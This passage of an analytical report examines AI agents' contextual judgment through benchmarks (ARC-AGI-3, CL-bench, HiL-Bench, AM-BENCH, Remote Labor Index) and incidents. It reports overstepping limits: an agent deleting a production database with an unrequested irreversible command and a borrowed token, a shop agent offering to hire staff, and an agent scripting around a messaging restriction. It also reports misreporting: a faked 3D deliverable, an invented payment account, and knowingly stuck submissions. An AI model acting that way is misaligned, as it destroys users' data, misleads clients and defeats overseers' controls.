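The difference was dramatic when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The scores below are for private games, and "effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

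| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At high effort, Astra scored 54.8 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the other harness, playing the same games. It could clearly work out the rules of nearly every game, so most of its failures on the Standard harness must have come from losing track of what it had already worked out.

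The effect of reasoning effort supports this. More reasoning helped a great deal on the Standard harness, probably because a model that forgets its reasoning has to redo it before every move. It hardly helped on the other harness. Oddly, Astra did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. Perhaps when it couldn't reason privately, it put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept.

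Memory explains only part of Astra's result, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, and Astra beat that score on the harder private games even with the Standard harness. A good memory can preserve an insight only once the model has reached it, and Astra was evidently better at reaching insights too.

These results also affect how far we can rely on the spring analysis. GPT-5.5 seemed unable to commit to a theory, but it normally played on a harness that discarded its private reasoning, so some of its indecision may have been forgetting. Forgetting can't explain why Opus 4.7 carried over a false theory about clicking from one level to the next.

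Part of the early gap between people and models may have come from perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes rebuilding five of the public games as short strings of text, with the logic as close to the original as possible. In these versions, people did not need fewer steps than models. The comparison is crude because some of the puzzles are spatial and lose part of their logic in text. ARC Prize had argued that perception wasn't what held models back, since Opus 4.6 mastered one game in the original format with the Duke harness. That shows the model could see well enough to play that game with a strategy someone had supplied, but discovering the strategy may require better perception.

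### Astra's notes

ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes some of the notes that Astra wrote for itself, in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured parts, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a three-step plan in which 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. Another note lists the grid position of each operation's control, so "rotate=(49,18)" means that selecting the cell at those coordinates rotates something. In wa30, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player will be at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

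These notes record what matters for the next moves and leave out nearly everything else on a screen of 4,096 cells. They also separate the state of the game from the rules that change it, which neither model did reliably in the spring.

Astra went further when ARC Prize let it write and run code through a harness called PRO-LONG. For tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find its way, then another for the rules of combat and a third to predict patrol movements. A fourth compared Astra's predictions with what happened. These programs formed an explicit world model with a built-in check. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its software together.

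Other developers have built this kind of checking into their harnesses. Retrodict, an agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can use a move on a proposed rule only after showing that the rule explains everything the agent has recorded so far. Opus 4.7's theory about teleporting would have had to pass that test. Another entry, Tycho, by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, builds a model of the game as a program, tries to falsify it and plans with it. Tycho scored 100 per cent on the public games in July. The entries' scores are self-reported, and the public games are a weak test, because ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

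### Can models learn unfamiliar worlds?

Astra's results are strong evidence that language models can form a model of a world they haven't seen before. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. An agent that can't predict what its moves will do has to try many of them. Astra's notes alone would be weaker evidence, since a model can write down a rule and then ignore it. The general-agents theorem would also lead us to expect a system that reaches varied and distant goals to have a model of its world.

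ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after models began to finish the games.

It remains unclear how new the games were to Astra. ARC Prize suspects that developers trained models heavily on material like its earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's own code for colours in its reasoning, though the prompt didn't mention it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 have little in common with the public ones, so it is harder to prepare a model for them in this way. But a developer could generate thousands of other games in the same style, and training on them would make a model better at this sort of puzzle. The model would still have to learn each game's rules, so its success would be real, but the skill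 might not extend far beyond such games, as Ning's results suggest for Opus 5.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the benchmark is tightly bounded and that its games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing changes until the player acts, and the player can tell it was right when it completes a level.

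An office has none of these properties. Colleagues edit files while an agent is working, and the effect of deleting a folder may not show for months. No signal confirms that the agent understood what the manager wanted. Exploration is also riskier than in a game. A player can press an unknown key to find out what it does, but an agent that deletes a folder to find out who needs it has already done the damage. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a model can learn how a strange system works when it can experiment freely and gets prompt, reliable feedback, but much of contextual judgment concerns what to do without those conditions.

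### Learning rules from documents

When experimenting is impractical, people usually read the instructions. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do the same. Experts spent an average of about 20 hours writing each of 500 sets of material, and wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The material includes product manuals, experimental data, the rules of new games and the laws of an imaginary country. The experts invented content, altered real facts or chose very obscure subjects so that models couldn't rely on their training. Without the material, one model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks.

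The context window contains everything a model needs for each task, so missing information can't explain a failure. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7 per cent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 per cent. Its successor, GPT-5.2, solved 18.1 per cent. Having GPT-5.1 reason harder raised its score by only 2.5 points. Models also did worse as the documents got longer, much as the agents on Lopopolo's team did with a single large instruction file.

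In one task, the model converts requests into commands for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants hazardous material delivered urgently in gusty wind, and demands that the model skip the safety checks by using a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command because the manual didn't list it. But its safe alternative left out the request for airspace clearance, which the manual requires, and didn't fill in which drone to send or where. It met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

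CL-Bench counts a task as solved only if the model meets every requirement, and tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements. A model with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of 16 requirements, independently of the others, would solve only about 19 per cent of the tasks. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model learned almost nothing from the document. All-or-nothing scoring is still right for some work, since a drone without airspace clearance shouldn't take off however good the rest of the plan is.

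### Why models miss local rules

Zhong, Li and colleagues examined the failures in July 2026, in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. They first tried 12 existing methods that help a model search a long document, reorganise it or check its own work. None raised GPT-5.1's score by even one percentage point, so finding the relevant passage didn't seem to be the main difficulty.

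They then sorted the requirements into content, meaning the facts an answer should state, and what they call local specifications, meaning the document's own rules for a valid answer. For example, a user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events. Spotting that an event number is missing is a matter of content. But a local specification, somewhere in the document's 40,000 words and word parts, requires the log to mark such a gap with an exact phrase, and an answer without that phrase is wrong.

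Of all the requirements, 55.4 per cent were local specifications, 22.6 per cent were about content, and the rest were ambiguous. A reader could infer only 23.3 per cent of the specifications from the user's request, but could trace 95.5 per cent to the document. This is much like starting a job in a new office, where the request is short and most of the conditions for doing the work properly are in a handbook that nobody mentions.

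Zhong and colleagues describe most of the failures in their tests as near misses, because GPT-5.1 met 76 per cent of individual requirements while solving 22.55 per cent of tasks. This seems generous, given that only 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures, failed by a single requirement, and failed tasks met fewer than two thirds of their requirements on average. GPT-5.1 met specifications slightly more often than content requirements (76.7 against 73.4 per cent), so specifications account for most of the errors mainly because they make up most of the requirements.

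The better evidence that they matter comes from an experiment in which researchers had the model list the document's rules before answering, write its answer with the list in view, check the answer against each item and repair what was wrong. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14 per cent, and two other models made similar gains. Giving the model a list from a different task, without the checking and repair, lowered the score to 19.8 per cent. When the model wrote its answer before the list, it reached only 23.67 per cent. Jo had suspected the same problem with the long car wash prompt.

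GPT-5.1's lists covered about 94 per cent of the specifications at least in part, although the model never saw the grading criteria. It still failed nearly 72 per cent of the tasks, and its own lists covered 83 per cent of the requirements it missed. Like the models that recommended walking, GPT-5.1 failed to apply knowledge it had, even when it had just written the rule down.

Nearly all these scores are from 2025 models. Models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to nearly solving it within months, so the scores are poor evidence of what Astra or Opus 5 could do with the same documents. The CL-Bench tasks most like ARC-AGI-3 were the hardest. They ask a model to find a law in experimental data or predict how a simulated system will behave, and the average score was under 12 per cent. Newer models may well have improved at this, but they have only someone else's measurements, so they can't test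 which of two theories is right by making another move, as Astra could in the games.

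## Do agents notice when they lack the information to decide?

The documents in CL-Bench contained everything a model needed, and a player in ARC-AGI-3 could discover the rules by experimenting. When the missing fact is something only people know, like the finance team's March habit, an agent can't learn it either way and has to stop and ask.

Noticing that information is missing is a different skill from inferring what a user left unsaid, as in the car wash question. A model that is good at filling gaps may make a sensible guess that is wrong. To avoid that, it has to recognise that several answers are plausible and that nothing it has access to would show which is right. Most benchmarks can't measure this skill, because they either give complete instructions or, like the iPhone tasks, leave the agent with nobody to ask.

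### Gaps hidden in ordinary tasks

*HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, was designed to measure it. The researchers took 300 tasks, half of them programming and half database queries, that leading models could mostly do with full information. Experts then removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task. The researchers call these gaps blockers and divide them into three types:

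- **Missing information (42 per cent).** A user wants to know how many "quick pit stops" there were, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is.
- **Ambiguous requests (36 per cent).** A user wants results for "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently.
- **Contradictory information (22 per cent).** A user wants statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

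Reviewers rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by searching or guessing. For example, an unspecified number of retries didn't qualify, because an experienced programmer would choose three. Models that couldn't ask questions had to fail at least 95 per cent of the time, and at least one model had to pass about 90 per cent of the time when it had all the missing information.

The agent works as usual but has an extra tool for asking a human. When the agent uses it, another language model compares the question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

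Agents can see many of the gaps in their information only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had the task description alone. An agent therefore can't ask all its questions at the start and has to keep noticing gaps as it works.

### Scoring the questions

An agent could find every blocker by asking about everything, but its user would soon stop answering. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine two measures. Recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. The combined score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

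Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of the blockers has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of only 8 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent. If it resolves the same four with five questions, its precision and Ask-F1 both rise to 80 per cent. An agent that asks only one question, which resolves a blocker, has a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of 20 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is 33 per cent.

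The four models in the main experiment passed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks with complete information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask. A pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The results for the two kinds of task were:

| Task and model | Passed, full information | Passed, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
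| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Programming, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
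| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

As in CL-Bench, all-or-nothing scoring makes the agents look worse than they were, since they had to resolve every blocker in a task to pass. Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of the blockers in database tasks, which have about four each. If it found each one independently, it would find all four in about 14 per cent of attempts, and at least once in three attempts on about 36 per cent of tasks, which is close to its actual pass rate. Recall, the share of blockers resolved, is therefore a better guide than the pass rate to how often agents notice missing information, and it is still low.

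The scoring of questions is also strict. The tool rejects broad questions, which a helpful colleague would probably answer, and it gives at most one answer per question, even if the question covers two blockers.

### How the models differ

The two GPT models rarely asked questions. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one per database task and otherwise went ahead on wrong assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 per database task, but many were too broad or about the wrong thing. Claude Opus 4.6 asked good questions on database tasks but poor ones on programming tasks, where barely a quarter of its questions addressed a blocker.

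All four found fewer than 40 per cent of the blockers in programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary engineering practice that they fall back on a common pattern without realising that the task needs something else.

The researchers describe these patterns as "stable behavioral fingerprints", but their own leaderboard casts doubt on that. GPT-5.5 found 53 per cent of all blockers, compared with 25 per cent for GPT-5.4, and had the highest overall pass rate at 29 per cent. One new release therefore removed much of the GPT models' reluctance to ask. The best results were still low in May, when *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) put them at around 30 per cent.

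### Noticing a gap and carrying on

An agent that doesn't ask may not have noticed that anything was missing, or it may have noticed and gone ahead anyway. In one HiL-Bench task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge, apparently without noticing that it had changed the task. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly that a task was impossible and then submitted an empty result.

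Trinh and colleagues conclude that Claude can detect uncertainty but doesn't act on it. They report that in nine of its 20 alignment failures (45 per cent), where it pursued the wrong objective or made something up, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted anyway. Claude had no way to ask questions in those runs. When it could ask, the figure was eight of 20 (40 per cent), not far above GPT-5.3-Codex's 12 of 34 (35 per cent). Claude was the only model that said outright that a task was infeasible, but these samples are too small to conclude that it ignores its own doubts more often than other models do.

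*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) used a cruder test, which replaced an agent's task with "xxxx" partway through and let the agent ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action instead of asking in 94.6 per cent of its responses in a simulated online shop and 36.7 per cent in a simulated science laboratory. Some of the models' responses acknowledged that the task was missing but proceeded anyway, while others showed no sign of noticing. However, the agents could still see the record of earlier steps, so they may sometimes have reasonably inferred what the user wanted.

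Going ahead without the missing information is also more defensible if the agent states its assumptions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, counts this separately from asking a question and from showing no awareness that information is missing. A reader who sees an assumption at the top of a report can correct it and have the agent try again, but stating an assumption alongside a permanent deletion is too late to prevent the loss.

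The two failures need different remedies. If an agent writes that it is stuck, its harness can require it to ask before it submits anything, but this won't work if the agent hasn't noticed that it lacks information. The harness may still affect how readily an agent asks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that a small OpenAI model asked three times as often in the company's Codex harness as in another harness, OpenCode. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but they haven't tested this.

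### Missing goals and missing constraints

Agents notice some gaps in their information much more easily than others. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 office and computing tasks and made versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Constraints are rules about what the agent may do, such as which records it may open. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times on each version, for 20,160 runs. They recorded separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the original constraints, including any it hadn't seen.

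With full instructions, agents completed 77.0 per cent of runs and obeyed the constraints in 98.7 per cent. Incomplete instructions produced very different failures:

| Problem with the instructions | Agent asked | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
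| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly asked for the goal and waited is counted as not completing the task. But many agents stopped without asking. With one combination of model and harness, the agent left the task unfinished without breaking any rules in 112 runs with a missing goal, and it asked a question in only 55 of them.

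The result for missing constraints is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. In one task, which was to find times for a meeting, the full instructions prohibited the agent from opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warned that these contained private information. The researchers removed both the prohibition and the warnings, and told the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". An agent that did so broke a rule it had no obvious reason to suspect existed. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test, because it still told the agent to avoid clearly secret material. Agents asked in only 5.8 per cent of those runs, although the tool descriptions again gave them little warning.

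Even so, the comparison shows why agents seldom ask about constraints. An agent that hasn't been told its goal soon finds that it can't continue, but one that hasn't been told about a constraint can still complete every step. It will suspect a gap only if it knows that such rules usually exist. A new employee who has worked in other offices would guess that payroll records are restricted even if nobody mentioned it. Huang and colleagues recommend that users state constraints before anything else. This is sensible advice, but it depends on users remembering rules that they take for granted.

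Here too, how often agents asked depended on the harness. Averaged over all incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6 per cent of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 per cent of runs in NullClaw but only 3.0 per cent in OpenClaw. Trinh and colleagues call poor help-seeking "a model-level flaw", but they tested every model in the same harness, so they couldn't have seen this effect.

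### When is a question worth the interruption?

An agent that has noticed a gap still has to decide whether to ask. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one. The same calculation works for asking a person. It uses four quantities:

- *b* is the agent's chance of being right if it goes ahead alone.
- *q* is the chance of a right result if it gets help.
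- *γ* is the cost of asking.
- *L* is the cost of a mistake.

Going ahead has an expected cost of (1 − *b*)*L*, while asking costs *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

*b* < *q* − *γ*/*L*

Suppose a question takes five minutes of the manager's time, restoring a wrongly deleted folder takes 500 minutes, and the agent will be right 95 per cent of the time after asking. It should ask unless it is at least 94 per cent sure. If it is 80 per cent sure, the average time lost is 100 minutes if it goes ahead and 30 if it asks. If the agent only moves the folder to an archive, and a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, the threshold drops to 45 per cent, so an agent that is 80 per cent sure should go ahead. Under this rule, reversible steps are preferable because they reduce the need to interrupt people. Ask-F1, by contrast, gives every blocker the same weight, regardless of how much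 damage a wrong guess would do.

This rule applies when the agent is about to commit to a decision. Earlier, it may be able to resolve its doubts by gathering more evidence. In a simulation, Shaikh found that an agent that only compared getting help now with finishing alone sought help in 68 per cent of cases and got 93.4 per cent right. An agent that also considered the value of further evidence sought help in 40 per cent and got 96.0 per cent right.

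The disruption caused by asking also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who supervises many agents and is only sometimes available. While a question is waiting, an agent can do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or search the records and withdraw the question if it finds what it needs. A question is less disruptive if the agent can keep working, and more disruptive if it delays answers to other agents.

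All of this depends on whether the agent's confidence is calibrated. A calibrated agent is right in about 80 per cent of the cases where it is 80 per cent sure. Shaikh proves that, at the break-even threshold, the average extra loss from using faulty confidence is at most *L* times the average error in that confidence. In the deletion example, an average error of 0.1 could waste up to 50 minutes per decision.

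The worst cases are when the agent is confident and wrong, because any threshold that makes it ask then will also make it ask when it is equally confident and right. When Shaikh made 30 per cent of the failures in his simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, and the agent sought help less often although it needed help just as much. An agent that doesn't notice that it lacks information has this problem. Better calibration wouldn't help an agent that notices but carries on anyway, because its confidence may already be accurate and it doesn't act on it.

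Shaikh's one test on real models is small. A 1.5-billion-parameter model attempted 257 programming problems, and a confidence measure based on its word probabilities ranked a success above a failure about 76 per cent of the time. The measure is useful but far from reliable, and the test provides little evidence of how well current agents can detect their limits.

### Can training improve the timing of questions?

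Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, to ask better questions. They trained one copy on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, and kept another 30 of each kind for testing. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and at the end earned the share of blockers it had found. It earned nothing for solving the task. For example, if a task had four blockers and the model asked five questions, three that each found a different blocker and two that were irrelevant or repeated, it would earn 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45.

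Precision and recall both rose on the test tasks in both domains, and the model solved more of the tasks. The copy trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about programming, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller than those within a domain.

This is good evidence that training can improve how an agent asks for help. A larger share of the model's questions found a blocker, so it wasn't simply asking more, and the transfer suggests that it learned more than a few database tricks. But the experiment doesn't establish the researchers' stronger claim that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it". Every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers, and both domains use the same question tool, so a model could do well in both by learning that something is always missing and that narrow questions get answers. The reward encourages this,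 because with four blockers still to find, a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of finding one.

A model with that habit would ask needless questions when a user's instructions were complete. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the trained model on complete and incomplete versions of the same task, much as CORE-100 pairs questions with and without an obstacle. *CLEAT* (2026), another method for training agents to ask, provides some evidence of this kind. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and when the test also included complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of cases. Training can evidently teach some restraint too. But that agent judged each instruction before answering, whereas many of the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks appear only during the work.

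Neither result shows that a model can learn to consider the stakes when deciding whether to ask a question. In the HiL-Bench training, the penalty for a wasted question is 0.1 whether a wrong guess would spoil the format of a report or delete the tax records.

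## What goes wrong when agents do real work?

An agent can fail at a job for reasons that have little to do with judgment, such as misreading a drawing, forgetting an agreement from last week or lacking a fact that only one colleague knows. Benchmarks can test these weaknesses one at a time, but real work mixes them together, so the most useful cases are those with a record of what the agent knew before it went wrong.

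### Faults that anyone could see

The broadest evidence comes from freelance work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and web games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave agents the original brief and files. Three people then compared each result with the professional's work and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

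When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Mazeika and colleagues drew on about 400 evaluations to sort the faults in the agents' work, counting a piece of work more than once if it had several:

| Fault | Share of agents' work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
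| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

The categories overlap, so between 36 and 53 per cent of the work was incomplete, corrupted or both. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and in some sets of pictures a house looked different from one view to the next. A person could spot these errors without knowing the client. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking means looking at a building design or playing a game.

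The analysis has no category for agents misreading what the client wanted, so it can't show how often that happened. The benchmark's design probably made it rare. The freelancers who had done the jobs supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers asked them for clarifications and missing material. The researchers also excluded projects that required talking to the client. The benchmark therefore shows whether an agent can do a job once someone has filled the gaps in the brief, but not whether it would notice those gaps.

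Judgment may still explain part of the largest category, poor quality. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Meeting those standards takes the kind of judgment that Collins found in master bakers. An agent may do poor work because it can't draw well or because it doesn't know what a professional would be embarrassed to send, and the scores don't show which. The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but that is weak evidence of a shared standard because nearly all the work failed.

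The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3. The later tests also gave agents more help, including up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise drafts, so the rise reflects better harnesses as well as better models. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had much the same setup, apart from a larger budget to cover Fable 5's higher prices, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the model.

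Some of the remaining faults are subtler. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing at first sight, but its prongs (the small claws that hold the stone) were crude and rounded. GPT-5.5 seems to have understood what a client wanted from a bathroom redesign and faked it. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

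Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it. This also suggests many failures come from weak perception and trouble operating software.

### Facts within reach

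Perception matters less in a job that consists mostly of handling messages and setting prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit but lost money. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves.

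The report describes the incidents in enough detail to suggest causes for them, although the last column here is an inference:

| What Claudius did | What it knew or could have found out | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Told a customer who offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that it would keep the request in mind | Online shops sold the drink for $15 | Judgment |
| Sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost | It could have researched the price before making an offer | Failure to check |
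| Charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where it was free | A customer pointed this out | Judgment |
| Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | An employee had explained that nearly all its customers were staff who qualified for the discount | Memory, or eagerness to please |
| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | Its real payment details | Invention |

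Missing information explains little of this, because Claudius already had most of the facts it needed and could have found the rest with a search. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. That would explain the discounts but not the missed Irn-Bru sale, which would have pleased the customer and made a large profit.

A year later, another agent's failure to check a fact did far more damage. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is a first-hand account by Crane, the founder of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, Claude Opus 4.6 was running in the programming tool Cursor. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes.

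The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token, which is a password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent's command took nine seconds and removed the database that PocketOS's customers were using and the backups stored on the same volume.

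When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It hadn't checked whether other environments used the volume, and it hadn't read Railway's documentation. An explanation like this is weak evidence of what caused the action, because a model can produce a plausible account afterwards from the record. But we don't need the explanation to fault the agent, because it ran an irreversible command that nobody had requested, using a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose.

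The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions that prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule doesn't literally cover storage volumes. Most people would see that a ban on overwriting old code applies even more strongly to deleting a database, but the agent, like Ryle's chess player, had the rule and didn't apply it.

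The agent may not have known that the volume held live data, but its uncertainty was a reason to stop. Suppose Crane could have settled the matter in five minutes, while a wrong deletion would have set the work back 30 hours. By Shaikh's rule, the agent should have asked unless it was about 99.7 per cent sure that the deletion was safe. The deletion looks like a failure of judgment, although it became a disaster because the token gave the agent too much access.

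### Procedures and permissions

Much of the later improvement came from changes to the agents' tools and procedures. A second Anthropic report titled *Project Vend* (2025) covers a later phase of the shop, run with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It could also compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records on customers and take payment before placing an order. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to a request for it. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times lengthened, but both were more realistic, and loss-making weeks became rare.

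Anthropic says the required procedures were among the most effective changes and concludes that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from past mistakes. But the company also changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and its staff had begun to tire of pushing for discounts, so the report can't show how much each change contributed.

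The improvement may seem surprising after the failure of hand-written rules in earlier AI research. A checklist worked here because every product request raises the same few questions. It helped much less with situations that nobody had foreseen:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius was ready to agree until another employee mentioned a 1958 American law that bans such contracts.
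- When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire her or him as a guard for $10 an hour. This was well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.
- During a vote on a name for a new managing agent, an employee claimed without evidence that his or her whole department had voted for one option. Claudius believed it, and later announced that a member of staff had become the shop's chief executive.

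The onion contract partly reflects missing knowledge, since few new shopkeepers would have heard of that law. The other two are clearer errors of judgment. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training for helpfulness, which led the models to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

Railway responded to the database deletion by making the same mistake reversible. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) reports that the company recovered all of PocketOS's data, which hadn't yet happened when Crane wrote. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since extended that delay to programs that send the command directly. The agent's decision would have been just as bad with the delay, but Crane could have undone the deletion.

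Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the website didn't make the choice obvious. Both have an interest in who is blamed, but they agree that the token in this case allowed far more than its job required.

People who build agents also prefer limits that don't depend on the agent's judgment. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations, then surveyed 80 others. One interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts to get around a restriction on broadcasting messages, and succeeded. About 81 per cent of survey respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the written instructions, for example by restricting access or requiring human approval.

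### What developers keep in their heads

Missing information plays a larger part in the context problem that Lyu and colleagues describe. Builders said that much of what an agent needs to know about a software project is not in the code or its documentation. A strange piece of code may exist because of a customer's old system or a failure years ago, and only the developer who wrote it remembers why. One interviewee said they could ask that developer, but "the model has no way to ask".

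Most of this is relational tacit knowledge, which the developers could explain if asked. A better search tool can't retrieve it, and giving the agent more of the project's files may only make the relevant parts harder to find. The builders' three main remedies were to write recurring conventions and pitfalls into short guides for the agent, supply information only when a task required it, and have agents pause and ask a person when something was missing. Between 73 and 84 per cent of survey respondents rated each remedy effective.

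These ratings are opinions, not measured results, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. The third remedy also shows that when agents have "no way to ask", the harness is often the reason, and developers can change it. Changing the harness won't be enough if agents use the chance to ask as poorly as they did in HiL-Bench.

Guides and questions may not convey everything, either. Another interviewee said that exceptional senior developers differ from strong graduates largely in taste, such as knowing where in a program to make a change, but had no idea how to define or measure it. A developer can explain in one sentence why an odd line of code exists, but probably can't explain taste that briefly.

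### Knowing when work is good enough

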